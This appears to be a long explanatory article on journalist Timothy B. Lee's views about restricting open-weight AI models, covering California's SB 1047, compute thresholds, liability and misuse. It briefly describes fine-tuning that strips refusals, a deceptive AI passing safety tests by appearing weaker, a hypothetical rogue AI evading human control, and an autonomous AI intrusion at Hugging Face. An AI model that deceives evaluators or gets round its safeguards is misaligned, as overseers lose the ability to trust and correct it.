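# Timothy B. Lee on whether open-weight AI models should be restricted

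## Who Timothy B. Lee is and what the dispute over open-weight models is about

Timothy B. Lee is a technology journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Open-weight models are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Lee's fullest public statement on them is *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, which the newsletter published in late July 2024. In it, he argued that strict limits on such models make sense if large models threaten human existence, but look excessive if they pose only ordinary risks. The dispute is about publishing a model's parameters, which a developer cannot undo. Publication gives startups and researchers a model that most of them could never afford to build, but also makes it available to anyone who means harm.

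Lee has covered technology, economics and public policy for more than a decade, at the Washington Post, Vox and Ars Technica before he went out on his own, and has a master's degree in computer science from Princeton. In *About Timothy B. Lee*, he traces his newsletter, Understanding AI, to first trying ChatGPT in December 2022, which surprised him more than self-driving cars or voice assistants had. He was then writing a newsletter on the economy and wanted to cover AI just as broadly, by explaining the technology and reporting on law, business and the labour market. He took no outside investors or donors and hoped to live on subscriptions alone, but the post list of Understanding AI (2026) includes a June 2026 pitch to advertisers, with a promise that paying readers will see no ads. The newsletter also publishes articles on AI models by a second writer, Kai Williams, which are not Lee's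 work.

Lee has long been interested in regulation, and he has misjudged its effects at least once. On his podcast, *AI Summer*, he revisited a 2010 bet with the writer Ryan Avent, who thought self-driving cars would mean his newborn daughter never needed a driver's licence. Lee won $500, but he had expected regulation to hold the cars back, and logistics and rare road situations slowed them more than regulation did.

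### What it means to publish a model's weights

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that applies them. The program converts a user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights through multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each word fragment that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During training, the developer's computers set the weights by making small adjustments, over and over, to improve the model's predictions. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released the week of Lee's article, has 405 billion parameters. A model's abilities depend on these numbers, so anyone with the weights file and enough hardware has a working copy.

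Engineers measure the computing used to train a model in floating point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Lee reported in Understanding AI that Meta's figure for that largest Llama model was 3.8 × 10²⁵. Lawmakers like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can say exactly what the model will be able to do. But it is a rough proxy for ability, since better methods produce equally capable models with fewer operations.

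A closed model stays on its developer's servers. People use it through an app, or companies connect their software to it through a paid interface, and they receive only its answers. The developer can therefore watch for abuse, block certain requests, close accounts, fix a fault for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, mentions that on 12 June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models from the market. Anthropic could do so because it held the only copies on offer.

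Someone who downloads weights needs no such permission. They can run the model on their own machines without anyone else seeing what they ask, or rent out access to it. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a small set of their own examples, for example to teach it a company's paperwork or change how it responds. They can then publish the result, which is called a derivative model. However, Lawfare pointed out that users of Meta's Llama 3.2 can tinker with the published weights but cannot retrain the model from the start, because Meta did not release the training data.

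That gap separates open weights from open source in the strict sense. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture to Harvard students, reserves "open source" for releases that include training data and code as well as weights, and describes a spectrum from open weights to open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe. Politicians and executives still call open-weight models "open source", including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, in the essay that accompanied Llama 3.1, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the California bill. Lee generally writes "open-weight".

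Once the file is out, a developer can do little more than take down its own download page. Copies remain on machines it does not know about, and anyone who has one can post it again. Downloaded copies also run without sending data back to the developer, so it has no logs to check for fraud or attacks.

People who download a model can also get around its safeguards. Some safeguards are filters that run alongside a closed model on the developer's servers, and anyone running a downloaded copy can leave them out. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. This training is part of the downloaded weights, but Lee noted research showing that fine-tuning easily removes the refusals, and concluded that Meta probably could not prevent it.

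The licence is the only control developers still have. Some licences impose almost no conditions. Others, including Llama's, forbid certain uses, and Google's terms for its early Gemma models reserved a right to restrict use remotely. Criminals are unlikely to care about these terms, and Lambert says courts have largely not tested them.

Companies also change how open they are. PBS dates Meta's release of the first LLaMA model to 24 February 2023, and for two years Meta was the best-known American publisher of weights. It then moved to a closed model called Muse Spark and promised to open it later, according to the analyst firm RedMonk (2026). By October, Lambert was listing licence terms for a "Muse Spark Open". OpenAI has gone from open to closed and partly back. Of the 96 models that RedMonk tracked in September 2026, 51% were open in some way.

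Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' test scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 93 days and Amazon's Ergo by 177. Test scores are an imperfect guide to danger, but these lags suggest that controls on closed models alone would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by only months.

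### The policy choices

Governments could decline to make special rules for open-weight models. They would then treat published weights as ordinary software and prosecute the people who use them to commit fraud or break-ins. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, comes close to this position. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes him in July 2026 warning against "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria". He was talking about AI regulation in general, just after the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled a strong model whose weights it planned to publish.

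Another option is to require tests before release. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, the psychologist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus asked for a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies to drugs, as Lee reported in Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. Such a rule can burden open models more than closed ones even if its requirements are the same for both. If testers miss a problem in a closed model, the developer can fix it the following week, but once a model's weights are published, it is too late. The United States has since moved towards prior review of its most powerful models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes the administration's 2026 framework as voluntary in name only and an emerging system of de facto licensing.

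Liability penalizes companies after harm occurs or deters them beforehand. California's SB 1047, the bill Lee wrote about, would have let the state's attorney general sue developers of very large models who failed to meet safety duties, which also covered derivative models. Liability can also fall on the companies that host models. According to The Week's *AI*, Trump administration officials in 2025 considered an order that would have let American companies offer Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach.

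A capability threshold would leave most models alone and keep the weights of the strongest ones private. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested this to the Senate in 2023. According to ChinaTalk, he wanted regulation to begin above a certain level of capability, with open source not permitted beyond it, and later added that "we shouldn't mess with models below the threshold." Such a threshold is hard to set and maintain. If it stays fixed while models improve, it will eventually cover almost every new model. If it rises with the state of the art, the same weights that officials thought too dangerous to publish one year become publishable the next.

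The last option is to ban models from particular countries, which in practice means China. A ban can apply to American companies that host or use the models, but it can't remove the files from the internet. A coalition of 200 smaller technology companies made this argument in a July 2026 letter to officials, quoted in The Week, and said a ban would mainly weaken American startups. Mozilla reported that by September, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

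A single bill can combine these choices. SB 1047 paired a threshold in FLOP with rules on testing and liability, which is one reason Lee's article on it covers so much of the wider dispute.

### The record of Lee's views

Lee's earliest relevant article is his report on the 2023 Senate hearing. It is free to read in full but undated. A 17 May 2023 post reproduced by Turing Post places Altman's testimony on the previous day, and Lee quotes an interview he did on the Wednesday of that week. In the article, Lee doubted Altman's proposal for a federal agency to license powerful models. He wrote that nobody had explained how it would work, and that it might entrench Google and OpenAI by making it harder for startups to build their own large models. He also argued that FDA-style testing might not protect against a superintelligent system, because a system good at deceiving people could pass the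 test by appearing weaker and kinder than it is. He suggested that Congress wait a year or two, fund research into AI's harms, and set up an agency to investigate weaknesses in computer security, much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes.

The same Understanding AI article has very little about open models. Lee cited critics of the European Union's draft AI Act who warned that sponsors of open-source models might lack the money to comply. He did not mention Llama, which was then less than three months old. The article is good evidence that he distrusted licensing more than a year before the debate over SB 1047 peaked, but weak evidence of any view on open weights themselves.

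A year later, Lee (2024) published *Not-so-large language models*, a product guide dated 9 May 2024 that introduced open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, Cohere and Databricks. The free opening explains that small models cost less to run, and the rest is for paying subscribers. The SB 1047 article followed in late July and is free in full. Lee had spent a week talking to supporters and opponents of the bill, so the article mixes their opinions with his own, but his conclusions are easy to pick out.

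In the last days of January 2025, Lee wrote two articles about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose open-weight model R1 had startled investors. In Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock*, which is free in full, he questioned American limits on chip exports to China but did not ask whether anyone should restrict the model itself. *I spent two days testing DeepSeek R1* (Lee, 2025), dated 30 January, is a hands-on review, and roughly its first half is free. He used the version hosted on DeepSeek's own website, not a downloaded copy.

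After that, less of the record is free to read. *The world is giving up on AI safety* (Lee, 2025), published on 12 February, gives non-subscribers a few lines on how the new Trump administration might approach the subject. In June 2026 Lee wrote two posts on government control of AI companies. The 15 June post concerned Anthropic's prospects of escaping the administration's export ban. The 29 June post was the one on de facto licensing, and its public part stops as Lee turns to OpenAI's wait for approval of its own new model. Neither that opening nor the one from February 2025 mentions open weights. Williams (2025), not Lee, wrote the newsletter's guide to the Chinese models, *The best Chinese open-weight models*, in December 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived the argument about open weights in mid-July 2026, but no title in the newsletter's list from June to 4 August refers to it.

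The podcast *AI Summer*, which Lee co-hosts with Dean Ball, fills some of the gap. Its episodes are free and last about an hour. Guests have included Lambert, who builds open models, and Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, who discussed a Biden-era rule on the spread of advanced chips and models. Lee and Ball also devoted an episode to DeepSeek on 29 January 2025. The published summaries don't include a verdict from Lee on whether to restrict open weights. The firm opinions on regulation in them are often Ball's, so attributing them takes care. For example, according to Lee and Ball's notes in *AI Summer*, Ball said in February 2026 that a federal licensing regime would repeat the FDA's mistakes, a complaint that is easy to confuse with Lee's doubts from 2023.

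Ball has also had employers with a stake in the dispute. He left the podcast in April 2025 and spent four months at the White House, where he worked on the administration's AI Action Plan. He returned to the podcast in February 2026 and later announced on The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he would build a policy team at OpenAI. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports a post he wrote that July, as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, arguing that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism".

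## How Lee read California's SB 1047

When Lee published his article in Understanding AI in late July 2024, SB 1047 had passed the California Senate by 32 votes to 1 and was awaiting a vote in the Assembly. Insiders told him it had a good chance there, which left a veto by Governor Gavin Newsom as the opponents' best hope. Lee warned that some complaints about the bill concerned clauses Wiener had already removed. But he agreed with critics that it could discourage companies from publishing large open-weight models. He based this on the bill's wording and his judgement of how a company's lawyers would react to it.

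Wiener denied any such aim, telling a sceptical audience at the startup incubator Y Combinator that week, "My goal is not to shut down open source." Lee did not question Wiener's sincerity, but his argument in the article was about what the bill would lead a company to do, which Wiener's stated goal did not address.

### From the threshold to Meta's lawyers

SB 1047 would have applied only to a "covered model", which in July 2024 meant one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost above $100 million. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 38% of the computing threshold, so the bill would not have covered it. Lee found it easy to imagine Meta's next generation exceeding the threshold. Existing models were closer to it than some legislators believed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis that defended the bill, put the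 threshold at roughly ten times the computing used for any existing model. A month later, the law firm Foley (2024) cited an estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Google's Gemini Ultra, which is half the threshold.

Above that line, Meta would have had to protect the model from theft during training and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. It would also have had to write a safety protocol giving "reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm". The bill defined critical harms as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human supervision; and other harms of comparable gravity.

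Lee thought the crucial point was that these duties extended to derivative models. Because anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, Meta would have had to vouch for versions that strangers had altered without its knowledge. Lee concluded that Meta might be able to comply only by keeping the weights private.

The state's attorney general could sue a company that broke the rules and seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of training the model. For a model that cost $100 million, that is $10 million, which Meta could easily pay. Damages were harder to predict and could include punitive damages. Meta might argue in court that the risk was reasonable given the model's benefits, and Lee thought it hard to say whether a judge would agree. But when one reading of a law involves millions of dollars of liability, a good lawyer advises the client to play it safe, and for Meta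 that meant keeping the weights of its largest models private. So his prediction could come true even if the bill didn't forbid publication, because uncertainty about what it permitted would be enough.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a popular newsletter on AI and supported the bill, accepted the prediction and welcomed it. "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped," he told Lee. Lee agreed about existential risks but doubted that this was true for ordinary ones. A commenter on Understanding AI's later article about the veto, who links two of Lee's essays as his own, took the same position. He wrote that he would probably want something much stronger than SB 1047 if he thought AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, but the arguments for existential risk had not convinced him.

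Lee overlooks one way Meta could have complied, which was to remove the refusals from its own model before release and test what the result could do. The protocol had to specify tests for derivatives as well as for the original model. If the altered version gave little dangerous help beyond what anyone could find in public sources, Meta would have had a fair case for publishing. The committee's June draft even excluded harms that came from publicly accessible information. On this reading, the bill would mainly have held back models that become dangerous once someone removes their refusals, which are the models Mowshowitz wanted to stop.

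But nobody had agreed on the tests. Andrew Ng, a machine learning pioneer who spoke after Wiener at Y Combinator, said he would have a hard time knowing what compliance required. In the podcast *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), the law professor Kevin Frazier said it was unclear which evaluations would reveal whether a model was going to cause critical harm. Even with results from such tests, a lawyer might have refused to approve a model's release.

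### Who answers for a fine-tuned copy

Lee wrote that the rules applied to "any derivative models created by fine tuning", but he left out a limit in the July text. As Foley summarized it, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used less than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone who used more than that became the developer of a new covered model and took over responsibility for it. For a model just above the threshold, the original developer was responsible for fine-tuning that used up to about 30% as much compute as the original training. An earlier version had set the limit at 25%.

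This limit would have given Meta very little protection, because changing how a model behaves takes so little computing. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) describes Dolphin, a version of the Chinese model Qwen 2 that was fine-tuned in about 0.03% of the original training time. Qwen 2 had answered questions about Taiwan and Xinjiang with the Chinese government's positions, and Dolphin's answers were completely different. If training time is a fair stand-in for computing, the same proportion for a 10²⁶ FLOP model would be 3 × 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of the bill's limit.

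The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also compared the amounts of data used in fine-tuning and in original training. According to OpenAI, a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 word fragments. Leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggested that GPT-4 had trained on 13 trillion, about 65 million times as many. The committee's analysis was written in the bill's defence, but it supported the central step in Lee's argument. On whether an original developer could guarantee a model's safety against all fine-tuning below the limit, the committee wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible."

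Defenders had a stronger case when they complained that critics exaggerated the bill's reach. The committee pointed out that SB 1047 created no licensing system and did not ban models above a certain size. The duty to be able to shut a model down had alarmed open-source developers, but it covered only copies the developer controlled. In Asterisk's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, Mowshowitz examined an earlier version of the bill and found that the 10²⁶ threshold excluded every released model and that people who built on open models had no duties. Scott Alexander, introducing that work in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, wrote that the bill had sounded bad because people were misrepresenting it.

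These points are a good answer to claims that SB 1047 would ban open-source AI or overwhelm startups with paperwork, but they don't address Lee's objection. A startup that fine-tuned Llama had no duties because Meta kept them, which is why Lee expected Meta to stop publishing its weights. Shortly before Lee's article, Lambert separated the two complaints in Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models*. One was that small developers could not afford to comply. The other, which he labelled the "impactful" one, was that liability for future derivatives would make organizations even more wary of releasing weights.

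To avoid this problem, Howard suggested regulating deployment, meaning the running of a system that people use, rather than the release of weights. A reader commenting on Understanding AI's article about the veto pointed out that rules about applications would not stop North Korea from fine-tuning a future Llama to attack infrastructure.

### The $100 million test

The version the Senate passed in May had no cost threshold. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and any model likely to perform as well as one trained on that scale in 2024. As training methods improved, the second clause would have covered more and more models. Under heavy criticism, Wiener removed that clause and also limited the bill to models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. State officials could revise the FLOP threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could change the dollar threshold,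 apart from annual inflation adjustments.

Lee put the price of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 at roughly $100 million, so the new test made little difference at first. Its effect would have grown as computing became cheaper. Suppose, for illustration, that the price of a given amount of computing halves every two years. Ignoring inflation, the largest training run that stays within $100 million then grows like this:

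| Year | Largest run for $100 million | Compared with the largest Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.6 times |
| 2026 | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5.3 times |
| 2028 | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10.5 times |
| 2030 | 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 21 times |

On that assumption, a model trained in 2028 with ten times as much computation as Llama 3.1 would cost about $95 million, and the bill would not cover it, however capable it was. Better methods would widen the exemption. If they halved the computation needed for a given level of ability every two years, a $100 million model in 2028 would match one that took 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2024 methods, sixteen times the original threshold.

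Lee saw both trends at work. AI companies had recently released mid-sized models that outperformed the largest of the previous generation, and he thought they might never want to spend more than $100 million on training a model. SB 1047 would then be "toothless". People who liked open-weight models would be pleased, but Lee argued that the bill's supporters should consider it a failure. They feared what powerful models could do, and a model's danger depends on its abilities, not its training cost. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had noticed the same problem, conceding in its analysis that the legislature might have to step in again if 10²⁶ FLOP came to cost less than $100 million and models of that size proved capable of critical harm.

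According to Lee, supporters accepted the compromise because they expected costs to keep climbing. Many of them agreed with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who projected that by about 2030 companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the computer clusters that train models.

The bill's effect on open-weight models therefore depended on how much frontier models came to cost. If they stayed below $100 million, the bill would apply to nobody. If costs rose so high that even Meta could not afford to give its weights away, the bill would hardly affect open models either. Lee thought there was a good chance that costs would exceed $100 million but stay low enough for Meta to keep publishing its weights if the law allowed it. SB 1047 could then split the market into a closed tier of higher-performing models and an open-weight tier of "much weaker models".

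He did not say how much weaker. Under the table's assumption, a developer unwilling to risk liability in 2028 could not publish a model trained with more than 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while a closed competitor with $1 billion to spend could train one with ten times as much compute.

The forecast also assumed that the strongest open weights would come from companies within California's reach. Howard noted in June that two Chinese open models were already generally stronger than Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. A California attorney general would have struggled to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no business in the state, so more of the best open models might have come from China without being much weaker. Lee's article does not discuss foreign developers, but Lambert warned in Interconnects that slowing down American open models would "heavily favor China".

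### The final text, the veto and SB 53

In August the bill changed again, largely in response to a letter from Anthropic. Tech Policy Press lists the main amendments, and the one that mattered most for Lee's argument replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Developers no longer had to vouch for a result. The new standard was closer to ordinary negligence law, so a developer that took sensible precautions would have had a defence even if someone's fine-tuned copy did great damage. The attorney general also lost the power to fine a developer before anything had gone wrong. Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* summarized the new position as fines only where a violation contributed to critical harm, and court orders otherwise. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that went to the governor, was a little stricter because it also allowed fines for an imminent threat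 to public safety.

These changes weakened Lee's case but did not eliminate it. Dean Ball complained in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that the duty of care still extended to fine-tunes made by other people. Courts would compare a developer's safety protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models. Most of those companies kept their models closed and could monitor how people used them, so Meta's protocol might have compared poorly. In the podcast with Rozenshtein and colleagues, Ball said he found it very hard to imagine how open versions of dramatically more capable models could exist under the bill.

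The final text also relaxed the rule on who counts as a developer. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model took over responsibility only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $10 million. But the bill's definition of a derivative included the same $10 million condition. Read literally, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than that, which would leave out the cheap fine-tunes Lee worried about. This was probably a drafting mistake, since the bill still required developers to assess the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A court might have had to decide which reading applied.

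The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August and the Senate gave its final approval the next day, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so no court ruled on it. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reported that the bill would have set a de facto national standard in the absence of a federal law. Foley summarised Newsom's concerns as being about which models the bill covered. Mowshowitz replied in Zvi that the safeguards mostly meant having a safety policy, publishing it and following it.

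Lee described who had which duties under the bill correctly, except that he left out the limit on fine-tuning. The bill's text doesn't show what a jury would have considered unreasonable, or whether Meta's executives would have overruled cautious lawyers. Meta's actions don't settle the matter either. Meta campaigned against the bill, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), but so did OpenAI, which had no comparable open-weight model to protect. Meta later moved to a closed model, Muse Spark, with no such law in force, so a company can have other reasons for keeping its weights private.

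According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Newsom then convened a working group on frontier models. Wiener came back with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It keeps the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold but drops the $100 million test, so cheaper computing no longer exempts larger models. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. Open-weight models are not exempt, because the law defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify. But SB 53 does not prohibit the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk or hold Meta responsible for how others fine-tune Llama.

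## How Lee weighed misuse against the benefits of openness

Lee predicted that SB 1047 would discourage Meta from publishing its largest models. How bad that would have been depends on how much harm and how much good the models could do, and his answer in Understanding AI was conditional:

1. If large models pose an existential risk, governments should regulate them strictly and nobody should make them freely available.
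2. If they pose only ordinary risks, their benefits count too, and a law like SB 1047 seems like overkill.
3. Large models probably do not pose an existential risk.
4. So SB 1047 was probably overkill.

Lee's conclusion in the July 2024 article depends on existential risk being unlikely, which he argued in other essays but not in this one. A reader who thinks AI may well kill everyone can accept the rest of the article and still want a stricter bill.

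Dan Hendrycks, a computer scientist who heads the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is such a reader. Lee called the fund the bill's most important co-sponsor and reported that Hendrycks believed there was an 80% chance that powerful AI systems would pose an existential risk in the coming years. As Lee worded it, this is the chance that AI will pose a risk of extinction, so the chance of extinction itself would be lower. Deciding what to do about open weights requires a different estimate, the chance that publishing a model causes a catastrophe that keeping it private would have prevented.

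Even a very small chance of extinction might be enough to justify restricting open-weight models. With about 8 billion people alive, a one in 10,000 chance amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, before counting future generations. On this reasoning, Lee has to be almost certain that publishing models adds nothing to existential risk, even if he thinks that risk is unlikely. The usual reply is that nobody knows how to estimate such chances, and with stakes this high almost any guess would justify almost any rule. In his article, Lee avoids the problem by treating existential risk as a yes-or-no question.

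### Why Lee doubts that AI could end humanity

Lee set out his doubts in *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, which he wrote for Understanding AI in autumn 2024, after Newsom's veto. The article mostly describes *AI Snake Oil*, a book by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, but Lee also quotes his own essays from 2023.

In one of those essays he argued that intelligence is no substitute for experience of the physical world. Thomas Edison, for example, tried 1,600 materials in search of a good light bulb filament. When readers of Understanding AI objected, Lee replied that a million fast AI systems could design a rocket far sooner than a human team, but somebody would still have to build and test it. Engineers can trust a simulation, he argued, only after comparing it with a real test. One reader answered that engineers get new skyscrapers right the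 first time by relying on what they already know. The reader argued that a hostile AI could use existing data in the same way, and would need to run its remaining tests only fast enough to outmanoeuvre people.

Lee also argued that humans owe their power more to large, specialised societies than to individual brains, and that a rogue AI would start without workers or factories. Replying to a reader of his first 2023 essay in Understanding AI, he imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, and still couldn't see how it would raise an army. Its factories would need permits, local officials would want to meet the CEO, and employees would work out what they were building. Other readers thought an AI could avoid these obstacles by taking over systems that people already obey, such as the software that directs warehouse staff.

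Understanding AI returned to the subject in 2025 with *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The review closely follows Lee's earlier reasoning. It predicts fast enough progress over the next decade that people should take superhuman AI seriously, and agrees with the book that developers can't reliably give AI systems the values they want. But it rejects the idea that such a system would become powerful enough to kill everyone. It argues that rival companies would probably have similar models within months, so a rogue AI would face "humans advised by the second-best AI".

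That argument could support open weights, though the review doesn't use it that way. If people need AI nearly as good as the best to stay safe, publishing weights helps by giving more people access to it. But several competing companies could provide much the same protection without publishing their weights.

Lee's preferred precautions don't depend on who holds the weights. He would keep the computers that run power plants and pipelines off the internet, and make sure human operators stay in control of military drones. This focus on securing the physical world, which runs through his other essays, is in tension with his statement in the SB 1047 article that existential risk would justify strict control of models. Most likely, he was granting the beliefs of the bill's supporters for the sake of argument. If models were that dangerous, physical precautions would presumably fail, and controlling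 the models would be the only remaining option.

### What openness is good for

Lee himself wrote that open weights benefit startups that can't afford to train a model, university researchers, and people who would rather run a model on their own hardware. He gave no figures for these benefits, although his argument requires weighing them against harm.

The article's arguments about competition come from people Lee quoted. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said at the Y Combinator event that open-weight models let "more small players" bring their ideas to market and could promote competition throughout the AI industry. Zuckerberg wrote that openness would give more people access to AI and prevent a few companies from holding all the power. He was also open about a commercial motive, saying that Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its data centre designs and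 having suppliers standardise on them. Lee was evidently sympathetic to both Khan and Zuckerberg but did not examine either's claim.

Most of these benefits come from open-weight models in general, while SB 1047 covered only the very largest. Few people could run even the biggest Llama 3.1 on their own device. At two bytes for each of its 405 billion parameters, it needs about 810 gigabytes of memory, dozens of times what an ordinary laptop has. People who run models on laptops choose much smaller ones, which the bill did not cover. Startups and universities that rent servers can use large models. If Meta had stopped publishing them, their loss would have been the gap between the best open model and their next best option, either a smaller open model or paid access to a closed one. Lee expected that gap to grow as closed models improved, which is why he worried about a two-tier market.

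### The truck analogy

Lee compared AI models to trucks to explain why he thought ordinary risks don't justify SB 1047. Trucks have many uses, but someone can also turn one into a bomb by filling it with fertiliser and diesel fuel. If the law made manufacturers certify that nobody would use their trucks to cause critical harm, they might be unable to comply. Lee thought it would be crazy to effectively ban trucks for that reason.

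Lee is right that neither Meta nor any other manufacturer can vouch for every buyer, but SB 1047 required only reasonable assurance against an unreasonable risk, which leaves room for some misuse. A truck maker could probably meet that standard, because very few trucks are used as bombs.

Trucks are also easier to control. Owners register them, police can trace their number plates, and manufacturers can recall them over a dangerous fault. Meta cannot register, trace or recall copies of Llama. Each additional truck also costs money, whereas someone who has stripped the safeguards from a model can copy it almost for free and post it online, where attackers can use it without the skill to remove the safeguards themselves.

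AI models also change faster than trucks. Next year's truck will carry about the same load as this year's. In May 2026, researchers published ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to turn 898 known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes the results: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 54 times, its successor GPT-5.5 succeeded 120 times, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times. Most other models succeeded fewer than 15 times. If one generation can more than double a dangerous ability, the limited harm from earlier releases is weak evidence about the next one.

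The analogy works better as an argument about where to put controls. Many governments restrict sales of the fertiliser that bombers use but still let people buy trucks. Lee favours the same approach for AI, with rules aimed at what an attacker needs in the physical world.

### Attackers and defenders online

Lee thought it very plausible that people would use language models to carry out cyberattacks, perhaps including one that did more than $500 million of damage. But companies could use the same models to audit their own systems, and he suggested that defensive uses "might vastly outweigh" attacks. That autumn, in Understanding AI, he quoted a more confident passage from Narayanan and Kapoor, who saw "every reason to expect" defenders to keep their advantage. They pointed out that hackers and software companies have both long had automated tools for finding bugs, that companies use them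 before release, and that on balance the tools have made software safer.

For this to keep working, defenders have to find a flaw before attackers do, fix it and persuade everyone to install the fix. AI has helped a great deal with finding and fixing. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported a 3 November speech by Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Horne said the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. But Horne warned that there could soon be an unprecedented rise in incidents, because attackers could now find flaws that organisations had tolerated for years.

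Three weeks later the NCSC announced that AI-assisted attacks had already increased. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which dates the rise to September. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks in which people used AI agents to break in through already known weaknesses. The attackers ran these agents with a kind of software that security professionals had originally built to test defences. Attacks had become cheaper largely because this software was easy to get and attackers could combine it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (people who sell unauthorised access to closed models).

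This confirms Lee's prediction of misuse, and it is a harm he has to weigh against the benefits of openness. It is unclear how large that harm is, because the NCSC did not say how many attacks there were or separate those that used open models from those that used resold access. If developers had kept all their weights private, some of the attackers would have turned to the resellers.

Safeguards do little to stop people misusing open models. The Decoder reports that the safeguards on current open models are easy to bypass, and some attackers may not need to bypass them. Willison found that recent Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, appear to have none of the restrictions on security work that American closed models have.

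In the summer of 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open-weight models on narrow cyber tasks and on longer exercises in simulated networks. GLM-5.2, released in June, was the strongest open-weight model it tested. It performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February on the narrow tasks, and Opus 4.5 from the previous November on the longer exercises. It therefore trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for the earlier open models that AISI had tested internally.

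Lee's argument depends on what defenders do with those months. While only closed models have a new ability, their developers can watch for abuse and help software companies patch the vulnerabilities the models find. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the lag held, open models would have reached that level between August and November. The rise the NCSC reported began in September, but the agency said the attackers' tools gave them no new capability, so the timing doesn't show that stronger open models caused it. In December the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), about the latest frontier models. With the same lag, comparable open models would be available to download between April and July 2027.

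### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best example of open weights helping defenders came from Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing open-weight models. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into the company's servers, stolen credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker.

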